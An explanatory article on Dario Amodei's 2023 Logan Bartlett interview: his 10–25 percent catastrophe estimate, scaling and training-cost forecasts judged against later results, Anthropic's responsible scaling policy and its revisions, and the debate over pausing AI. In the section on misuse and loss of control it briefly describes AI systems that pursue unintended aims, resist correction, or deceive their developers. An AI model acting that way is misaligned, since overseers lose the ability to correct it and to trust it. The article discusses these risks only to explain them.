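# Dario Amodei's October 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show

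## What was the interview, and what did it cover?

On 6 October 2023 the software investor Logan Bartlett released a podcast conversation with Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The conversation, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), is episode 82 of The Logan Bartlett Show and runs for 1 hour, 49 minutes and 18 seconds. Its producers presented it mainly as a forecast, with "detailed predictions on the AI industry for 2024, 2025, and beyond". It is better known for a short passage near the end in which Amodei, whose company sells the technology in question, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Writers on AI have repeated that range ever since.

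Bartlett works at Redpoint Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that at the time managed about $6 billion and counted Snowflake, DraftKings, Twilio and Netflix among its investments. His show comes out on Fridays, and most of his guests found companies or invest in them. The show's own description offers "the real inside baseball of tech, entrepreneurship, and start-up investing", which helps explain why a conversation now famous for its odds of disaster also has chapters on fundraising and on advice for people building products. AI risk was not a new subject for the host, though. In May 2023 Bartlett (2023), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity*, had given more than three hours to Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. (Anyone searching for the Amodei episode should know that The Logan Bartlett Show also appears in podcast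 directories under the name *Cartoon Avatars*.)

Amodei was 40 when the episode came out. He had trained as a physicist, earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, and worked on machine learning at the Chinese company Baidu and at Google Brain before joining OpenAI in 2016. He became vice president of research there and worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, as Mike Froman noted when introducing him at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. These were language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had much the same design but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. Amodei also led a safety team at OpenAI and a team that studied how models improve with size.

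Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who became its president, and five other people from OpenAI. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). When that article appeared, ten days before the Bartlett episode, Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from investors including Google, Salesforce and Amazon.

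### The year 2023

In the seven months before the interview, the dangers of AI had gone from a specialist concern to front-page news. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Amodei, signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

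On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on principles for regulating AI, together with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* describes the hearing as surprisingly focused on existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival or its whole future.

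On 19 September Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a set of rules that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. On 25 September Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. People were still arguing about a pause. *We're not ready*, an essay from that autumn by the husband of Anthropic's president, responded to people who wanted him to say publicly whether he favored one. He had been spending his time on getting companies to adopt policies like the RSP.

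Amodei gave many interviews in these months. In July, he discussed the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI at a Fortune conference (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). In August, he spoke for almost two hours in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. In September, he talked about scaling and Anthropic's methods with an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). The subjects overlap heavily, and an unsourced Amodei remark from 2023 could come from any of these interviews, so it matters which words are from the Bartlett recording.

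### Misuse, loss of control and p(doom)

Three terms come up constantly in arguments about the interview.

Misuse means people using AI to cause harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the training might ask a model which steps to take, in what order, and why an attempt failed. The model does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user's purpose and from the number of people who could act on such a purpose once expertise is easy to get.

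Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that pursue aims people did not intend and cannot correct. It can happen because developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing its aims into it directly. A model can score well for reasons its developers never had in mind. In a chatbot, this may lead to nothing worse than a strange answer. A system that works alone for long periods, with access to computers and money, could do a great deal before anyone noticed, and might resist correction.

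The two dangers also call for different defenses. To prevent misuse, a company can train its model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts, and protect the model's files from theft. Refusals and account checks do little if the model's own aims are at fault. Developers then need ways to shape those aims and test whether they have succeeded, which is a harder and less settled area of research. Amodei had already treated the two dangers separately in his August conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which has one chapter on bioterrorism and another on misuse versus misalignment (the usual term for a gap between an AI system's aims and those of its makers).

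P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The P is mathematical notation for probability, and "doom" began as something of a joke among people who discussed AI risk online. A commenter on the forum LessWrong seems to have coined the term in 2009, and it became widely known in 2023. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains it as the probability that things go badly with AI, and specifically that AI destroys humanity. Other speakers use the term more broadly to include, for example, a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

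The time span and the condition also vary. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that anybody builds AI far beyond human ability this century, and a one in five chance of catastrophe if they do. That person can truthfully answer "20 percent" if the question assumes such AI will be built, or "10 percent" if it doesn't. Comparing two people's numbers therefore doesn't reliably show whether they agree. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that he hated the term. The chapter list for the Bartlett episode uses the heading "Probability of AI Catastrophe" instead.

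### The conversation in order

The producers published 24 chapter headings with starting times, from which one can work out how long each subject took.

After an 80-second introduction, Bartlett and Amodei spent the episode's longest chapter, 13 minutes, on how Amodei came to join OpenAI. At 14:31 they began a six-minute discussion of whether scaling and AI safety are intertwined. They discussed whether safety work requires building large models as part of the story of OpenAI, before they got to Anthropic.

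The chapter on Anthropic's early days starts at 20:31. Two chapters on investors follow, starting with 15 seconds on Amazon. The next is a minute and a half on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone on trial for fraud the week the episode came out. Bartlett and Amodei then spent five minutes on Anthropic's business and three and a half on advice for builders.

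The first chapter devoted to risk was a two-minute discussion of whether to pause AI progress, starting at 34:26. After a brief chapter on the future of AI, they spent seven minutes on Amodei's biggest safety concerns, starting at 37:55. At 44:57 they turned to how Anthropic deals with bias in its models. They discussed the RSP, then less than three weeks old, for just over seven minutes from 49:29, and Amodei's testimony before Congress from 56:36.

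The chapter titled "Will AI destroy humanity?" begins at 59:25 and lasts 35 seconds. It is easy to confuse with the passage that made the interview famous, which comes almost 40 minutes later.

The part of the interview between the two is mostly about technology. Amodei and Bartlett compared GPT-3 with GPT-4, then spent seven minutes on a chapter titled "The memification of a CEO". From 1:09:30 they discussed what had surprised Amodei most in AI, and from 1:17:03 why he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that matches people across most mental work. The predictions begin at 1:21:50 and last 12 minutes. Their chapter heading mentions only 2024, although the episode's title goes up to 2030. At 1:33:45 they turned to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. These models are relevant to misuse because a developer cannot take them back after release.

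The discussion of the probability of catastrophe lasts two minutes and 49 seconds, from 1:38:03 to 1:40:52, or about a fortieth of the episode. The next segment, on misuse, lasts almost four minutes, and the final four and a half minutes cover Amodei's optimistic outlook.

| Subject | Chapters | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and forecasts | Future of AI; GPT-3 and GPT-4; surprises; the term AGI; 2024 predictions; optimistic outlook | 33 |
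| Risk and safety | Scaling and safety; pause; biggest safety concerns; RSP; "Will AI destroy humanity?"; probability of catastrophe; misuse | 29 |
| Career and business | OpenAI; Anthropic's early days; Amazon; FTX; business today; advice for builders | 27 |
| Politics and policy | Bias; Congress; open-source models | 12 |
| Other | Introduction; "The memification of a CEO" | 8 |

Chapter headings are only a rough guide to what was discussed, and some chapters could go in another row. If bias and open-source models count as safety questions, the time spent on risk comes to 38 minutes, a little over a third of the episode. The rest was about Amodei's background, how Anthropic earns its money, and what the models would do next.

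### The recording and other evidence

The recording is the best evidence of what Amodei said, and it is free on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Podcasts. Redpoint also released it on its AI podcast, Unsupervised Learning, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*. The full title also includes "AI Doom Chances", so the firm's own producers chose to mention the three-minute passage in the headline. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of the original episode.

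The chapter headings, which the producers wrote, are weaker evidence than Amodei's own words. They show that a subject came up, when, and for how long, but not what he said about it. For example, a reader can't tell from the heading "Should we pause AI progress?" whether he said yes, said no or changed the subject.

The headings help date the recording, for which The Logan Bartlett Show gives only a publication date. Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September and Amazon announced its investment on 25 September, so Amodei and Bartlett probably spoke in the last days of September or the first days of October. This is uncertain because the passage on Amazon lasts only 15 seconds, and a producer could have added it afterwards.

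Dated quotations of Amodei by other people provide a further check. On 17 October 2023, eleven days after the release, the technology newsletter Newcomer cited his estimate of 10 to 25 percent when introducing *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), its podcast episode on doomsday scenarios. Newcomer wrote that he had "recently pegged" the chance in that range and quoted him directly, but did not mention Bartlett or the show.

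## What did Amodei predict about scaling, training costs and AGI, and was he right?

Amodei expected larger training runs to keep producing better models, and they have. He also expected the cost of a run to rise about tenfold a year, but it has risen more slowly. He avoided giving a single date for AGI, so his forecast there is harder to judge.

The episode notes of The Logan Bartlett Show don't include any of Amodei's figures. Those come from other interviews, two of them from August and September 2023, though he probably told Bartlett much the same.

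### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight co-authors published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. As long as the model and its training data grew along with the compute, loss fell along a smooth curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the compute. Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes large increases in compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

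Because loss is a logarithm, an 11 percent fall from ten times the compute matters more than it might seem. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 5 percent, and one with a loss of 2.67 gives it about 7 percent. The later gains may also be worth more than the early ones. Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why scaling works in an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Amodei said that nobody really knew, but guessed that models first pick up common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and then rarer and subtler ones. He said the curves were already starting to bend, but that the last bits of accuracy might separate a physics paper by Einstein from one by some other physicist.

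The loss curve can't be used to predict when a model will learn to add or write working code. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny share of that text, so a model can go from very bad at arithmetic to reliable while the average barely changes. Amodei compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than a particular day.

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly only because of how people score them. Amodei told Patel that a model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum might climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it got the sum right. Long tasks exaggerate the effect because small gains on each step multiply. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the task in about 1 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it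 will complete 36 percent, and at 99 percent it will complete 82 percent.

A scaling law supports a forecast that models will improve, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will be able to do in a given year. Amodei was confident that models would improve. In his September 2023 piece with Midha, he said that scaling would bring large improvements even without better algorithms, and that everyone, himself included, tended to underestimate them. He had also told Patel that he didn't expect a shortage of data to stop progress.

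Both forecasts have held up. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that scores had risen from about 3 percent to between 72 and 80 percent in some 18 months (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Models have continued to improve since.

Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei correctly told Patel in 2023 that longer tasks would depend on this kind of training, but he underestimated how much compute it would take. He said then that he didn't expect it to need much extra compute. Two years later, he described it to Kantrowitz as a second stage of training that companies were scaling up together with the first.

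He has also come to use the idea of scaling more loosely. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, commented that this reinterprets scaling laws the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about the number of transistors on a chip, so that they could say it still held. That seems fair. The looser claim may well be true, but it is harder to refute because cognitive capability has no agreed unit, whereas a model's loss can be measured precisely.

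### What a model costs

Amodei told Patel that spending on the largest models would increase about 100-fold, but gave no date. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that in the same month he suggested models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". On 25 September, days before the Bartlett episode, Amodei and Midha published much the same schedule.

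He discussed the subject again in 2024, with the journalist Ezra Klein in April (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost*) and with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in June (ITPro, *$100 billion to build an AI model?*). In November he gave new figures to the podcaster Lex Fridman (Data Center Dynamics).

| Date and interviewer | Cost at the time | Forecast |
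|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Midha | About $100 million | About $1 billion in 2024; several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 |
| April 2024, Klein | About $100 million; closer to $1 billion for models in training | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| June 2024, Tangen | About $100 million; closer to $1 billion for some models in training | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026, "maybe 2027" |
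| November 2024, Fridman | About $1 billion, give or take a factor of three | A few billion in 2025; perhaps above $10 billion in 2026; $100 billion clusters by 2027 |

Over those 14 months the $10 billion model slipped by about a year.

Costs had been rising much more slowly than this. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a 2024 study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of training 45 leading models. They counted the energy for the final training run and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. On that basis, costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

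At 2.4 times a year, a $100 million training cost would grow to $576 million in two years, or $961 million at the top of the confidence interval. At ten times a year, it would reach $10 billion. Amodei was therefore forecasting a sharp break with the trend. He had a reason to expect one, because investors had started putting much more money into AI after ChatGPT, and a trend that began in 2016 would mostly reflect the years before that.

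Some of the gap comes from what people count as the cost of a model. The narrowest measure covers only the final training run. Broader measures also include the many smaller experiments that come before it, some of which fail, and the researchers' pay. When Cottier and colleagues worked out the full development cost of a few models, including GPT-4, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of it.

The cost of a data center is different again, because a company can use it for years and for many models. If a $10 billion data center lasts four years and a company devotes all of it to a single training run for three months, the run uses a sixteenth of the data center's life, or about $625 million. A "$10 billion data center" and a "$10 billion model" are therefore very different, but Amodei moved between the two. He spoke to Midha about the cost of models. By the time he reached 2027 in his answer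 to Fridman, he was talking about clusters, the large groups of linked chips that fill a data center. Data Center Dynamics presented his whole series of figures as a forecast about data centers.

AI companies rarely disclose what a training run costs, so the best evidence is outside estimates and a few remarks. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost roughly $500 million. It also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's main 2024 models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

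Later in 2025 Amodei again described costs of $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, in a hypothetical example that begins with "Let's say". Dubach quotes it in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. Amodei was explaining how an AI company can lose more money every year while each of its models earns back twice what it cost. The company in his example loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third because it keeps paying for the next, larger model. Since he made up the figures for the example, they are not evidence of what Anthropic spent.

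On these estimates, the forecast of $1 billion models in 2024 was too high by a factor of two or more, a near miss that falls within the margin Amodei later gave Fridman. The forecast of a $10 billion model in 2025 was too high by a factor of about 20 if it meant a final training run. It is close only if "a model" includes everything a leading company spends on research compute in a year, and most listeners would not have understood it that way.

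Nobody can score the figures for 2026 until there are good estimates of this year's training runs. Amodei told Fridman that companies would probably aim to build the $100 billion clusters by 2027. He was right about the ambition. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. But as he pointed out to Kantrowitz, such announcements cover several years of spending and are sometimes not yet funded.

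### AGI and dates

Amodei and Bartlett spent almost five minutes on why Amodei dislikes the term AGI. In July 2025 he bluntly told Kantrowitz that AGI and superintelligence were "totally meaningless" terms that sounded like marketing. He gave Patel a better argument in 2023. He no longer thought that what he was seeing matched how some writers on AI had pictured intelligence, as a line on which the village idiot and Einstein stand so close together that a machine would pass both at almost the same moment. Models were perhaps already superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but they made silly mistakes in simple mathematical proofs. He compared Claude to an intern in most areas and a savant in a few.

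If AI gains skills at such different times, no single date marks when it matches people, and "When will we have AGI?" has several answers. Amodei preferred to ask when AI would become dangerous, when it would take over research from people, and when it could do the work of an average person. He suspected all three would happen within a few years, but was willing to put a date only on an easier threshold. He said that within two or three years, someone might talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought only a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments was likely to prevent this.

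That window closed in August 2026, and the forecast was right. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a model at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Five minutes is much shorter than an hour, but models have improved a lot since then, and in late 2026 few people would dispute that the leading ones are generally well educated. Amodei also said that a model could reach this level without transforming the economy, because companies take time to fit new tools into their work.

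Amodei also warned the Senate in July 2023 that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He clarified to Patel that he meant a substantial risk, perhaps 50-50, rather than a certainty. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon. This fits the forecast, though showing that the model could give such help would be stronger evidence.

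His later predictions were about much more capable systems. In an October 2024 essay, he replaced the term AGI with "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. The next month, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he reached a similar view by extrapolation. He said models had gone from high school to undergraduate level and were starting to reach PhD level, advancing about a step a year. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

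Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this prediction will clearly have failed by mid-2027. Its more modest forecast is that by early 2027 AI might double the speed of research engineering inside AI companies and will usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. The post also criticizes Amodei and Anthropic for implying a probability above 50 percent in some statements and sounding less sure in others. That makes the prediction hard to score even after its date has passed.

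As of December 2026, models often finish day-long software tasks, so the more modest forecast looks about right or a little slow. Anthropic's own prediction has a few months left. AI already works at the level it described in mathematics, and people will probably disagree about what counts as "most fields". Amodei seems to have allowed himself more time. He thought powerful AI was still a few years away in the Dwarkesh Podcast's February 2026 episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

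In the same conversation, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He sounded less sure by September, when CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that he called the speed of progress a warning sign. CBS titled a video of him with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. The two remarks don't necessarily conflict, because someone who was too optimistic about one deadline can still underestimate the pace elsewhere.

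### The chance of a stall

Amodei told Kantrowitz on 30 July 2025 that there was a "maybe 20 or 25%" chance that models would stop getting better within the next two years, possibly because of a shortage of data or compute, or for a reason nobody understood. If that happened, he said, his warnings would look silly and people would make fun of him, and he was fine with that.

This figure is the chance that AI stops improving for a while. It is easy to confuse with the 10 to 25 percent estimate from the Bartlett episode, which is the chance of a catastrophe. A stall would, if anything, postpone the dangers Amodei worries about most.

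The two years end in July 2027. As of December 2026, seventeen months in, there has been no stall. If none comes, the outcome Amodei considered three to four times as likely will have happened, but one result isn't enough to tell whether 20 or 25 percent was the right probability of a stall.

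## Why was Amodei building AI he thought dangerous, and why did he reject a pause?

Amodei justified building AI by arguing that others would build it anyway, and that a careful company among the leaders could make the whole industry safer. He rejected a pause in 2023 and still does, but since September 2026 he has wanted the industry to slow down.

### The case for building it

Amodei's argument began at OpenAI. Fortune quoted him in September 2023 as saying that he and some colleagues there had believed two things more strongly than most people around them. They thought that models would keep improving with more compute, and that compute alone would not give a model good values, so somebody also had to work on safety. They left to start a company based on both ideas.

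The case for people worried about safety building the most capable models themselves also depends on a third belief, that safety research can't get far on weak models. Anthropic made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only once models are capable enough. Some remedies also need a capable model. Anthropic's constitutional AI method, for example, needs a model that can understand a list of written principles, because the model criticizes its own answers against them and is then trained to favor the improved answers.

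This justifies having capable models to study, but not selling them. Training runs are so expensive that a company paying for them needs investors and customers, and it has to compete with OpenAI and Google for both.

The last part of Amodei's case is that Anthropic can influence other AI companies, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks this works. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

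At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said, accurately, that rivals had followed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) within months. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether either company trained or released any model differently as a result.

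Fortune (2025) reported a statement in which the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, and said this was not a race to the top. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the transparency standard he wanted would apply to Anthropic too.

These statements all come from outside the Bartlett interview. The passages people have quoted from it are about the RSP and a pause.

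### How the first RSP worked

Amodei told Bartlett that the RSP "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary", when a specific type of model poses a critical danger.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is no more useful to an attacker than a search engine, and Anthropic put its 2023 models at this level. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

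Higher levels required better protection against model theft and stricter conditions for release. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the required safeguards, the company had to stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were in place.

To find out what level a model had reached, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months, even in the middle of a training run. The tests included fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, so that a model's refusals wouldn't hide its abilities.

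Suppose the last model Anthropic tested took one unit of effective compute, and a new training run uses two units a month for five months. After two months the run reaches four units, so a test is due. Testers take a copy, train away its refusals and ask for help with making a dangerous virus. The copy gives them nothing they couldn't find in a textbook, and the run continues. Another test is due three months later, even though the run never reaches the next fourfold increase, at 16 units. This time the model finds mistakes in the testers' laboratory procedure that no textbook would have helped them find, so it counts as ASL-3.

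If Anthropic has ASL-3 security, it can train a more powerful model. Otherwise it has to stop and improve its security first. It also can't release the new model until experts have tried hard to get dangerous help out of it and failed.

Amodei told Bartlett that at higher levels a developer might have to "very affirmatively show the safety of the model", for example by looking inside it as if with an x-ray. Anthropic admitted in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that this was generally not possible yet. A participant in the LessWrong dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the RSP an IOU on the most important questions, but thought that was probably acceptable.

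### The "extreme position" and the LessWrong debate

About 49 minutes and 40 seconds into the interview, Amodei placed the RSP between two extremes. One was to "build things as fast as possible" and release as much as possible. The other came from finding AI really scary, and he had some sympathy for it. Its most extreme version was to stop building the technology, either indefinitely or for a specified time. "That extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either," he said.

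The quotation that spread online leaves out some words just before that verdict, where a reason would normally come. It shows that he rejected a pause, but it is poor evidence of why.

Many people came across the passage through an argument on LessWrong. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, started it eight days after the episode came out. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into RSPs. Anyone without such a condition, he wrote, wants a permanent stop, which he sympathized with but thought unrealistic for now. He added that companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones, and that governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most companies have voluntarily adopted a standard.

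In the LessWrong comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a critic complained that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that promoted RSPs, was portraying supporters of a moratorium as extreme. Someone asked where ARC had done so, and another commenter posted the Amodei passage. In a further reply, someone pointed out that Amodei wasn't speaking for ARC. The critic admitted that "extreme" had been imprecise and reworded the complaint.

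Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe used the same passage later that month. They wrote that companies racing to build AGI kept using Amodei's framing against them. They accused people in AI safety of lying by praising RSPs in public while privately believing that all progress toward AGI should stop. A commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15.

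Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, held roughly the two views that Leahy and Gabe described, but stated both publicly. That autumn, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, including work on better chips and algorithms. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers stayed on roughly their current course and soon built AI capable of it.

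However, Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while others continued, or governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, which would let AI advance suddenly when the ban ended. He thought RSPs could win support from people who didn't share his fears, because they would only have to agree that certain test results would justify stopping.

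Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause, objected to the assumption that a pause would be temporary. A company that stops until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure to restart as it did to build them. He wanted developers to demonstrate safety to an outside body before restarting, and to stay stopped if they couldn't. Greg Colbourn, another advocate of a pause, compared AI companies that didn't know how to respond to such calls with fossil fuel companies that didn't know what to do about climate change.

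David Krueger, a machine learning professor, disputed Hubinger's claim that developers could use the tests to measure dangerous abilities reliably. He argued that people keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model, such as having it reason step by step, and that a model connected to other software can do more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim, but thought the gains from such methods were generally small compared with those from scaling. Krueger's warning looks right, since step-by-step reasoning has become one of the main sources of progress.

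Two other commenters discussed Amodei's remark to Bartlett about slowing down only where absolutely necessary. Adam Scholl quoted it as evidence that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrain scaling so little. Joe Collman, who had found the quotation, was more worried about overconfidence. To slow down only where necessary, a company must know where that is, and it might find out too late. Such a policy therefore protects best against dangers the company has already thought of.

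### Building AI at odds of 10 to 25 percent

Many people find Amodei's position hard to accept. They argue that nobody should build the technology if there is even a one in ten chance of a catastrophe for civilization. A commenter under the post by Leahy and Gabe could make sense of Amodei's conduct only by guessing at beliefs he hadn't stated. The commenter thought anyone leading a top laboratory with a p(doom) that high should be speaking out much more.

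The objection doesn't depend on the exact number. A commenter defending the six-month pause under *RSPs are pauses done right* wouldn't trust anyone's intuition that each tenfold increase in compute carried less than a 1 percent risk to humanity's survival. Even a 1 percent risk, the commenter pointed out, means 80 million expected deaths among people who don't know anyone is taking this risk with their lives.

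Amodei argues that he can't choose between this risk and no risk, because many others can build powerful AI. On that view, one should compare the risk with and without Anthropic. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent without the company and 18 percent with it, Anthropic would make the world safer, even though it would be helping to build something with an 18 percent chance of ending in disaster. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei also argued that the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejected the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

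The same arithmetic could count against Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone build faster and leaves less time for safety work, the risk with the company in the race might be 23 percent. Anthropic is also no longer a small company trying to keep up. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to list on the stock market.

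Amodei acknowledged the problem when he wrote that a race to the top works better if Anthropic is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic improves its rivals' safety or how much it speeds them up, and the case for the company depends on which effect is larger.

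Every leading company, including the least careful, can argue that others would build AI anyway, so the argument can keep all of them building even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. A company acting alone can't solve this, but an agreement or a law might.

### What happened to the commitment to stop

If others would build dangerous AI anyway, they would still do so if Anthropic's own test results required the company to stop. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

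A later comment under *RSPs are pauses done right* points out that the second version, from October 2024, reversed this. Under that version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. This ties Anthropic's standard to that of its least careful competitor, which is roughly the opposite of a race to the top.

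The same comment quotes Karnofsky saying on a later podcast, after he had joined Anthropic, that RSPs had never been about promising to pause no matter what everyone else was doing. He may well have intended that, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of the first policy, and readers in 2023 had good reason to take the commitment at face value. Another commenter noted in early 2025 that Anthropic still hadn't added requirements for ASL-4, and thought Hubinger's title was roughly right only for RSPs that governments enforce.

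In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The policy had some effect, since Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But the promise that Hubinger had called a pause done right lasted about 13 months in its original form. In November 2026, Amodei still wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and no test result would trigger it.

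### From rejecting a pause to pacing

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (August 2025), John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the bigger risk was slowing AI down and losing its benefits. Amodei replied that he understood the harm of delay because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. He also said that pausing was impossible, because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and there was enormous financial pressure against it. He preferred to give up a little speed for safety, for example by accepting economic growth of 9 percent instead of 10.

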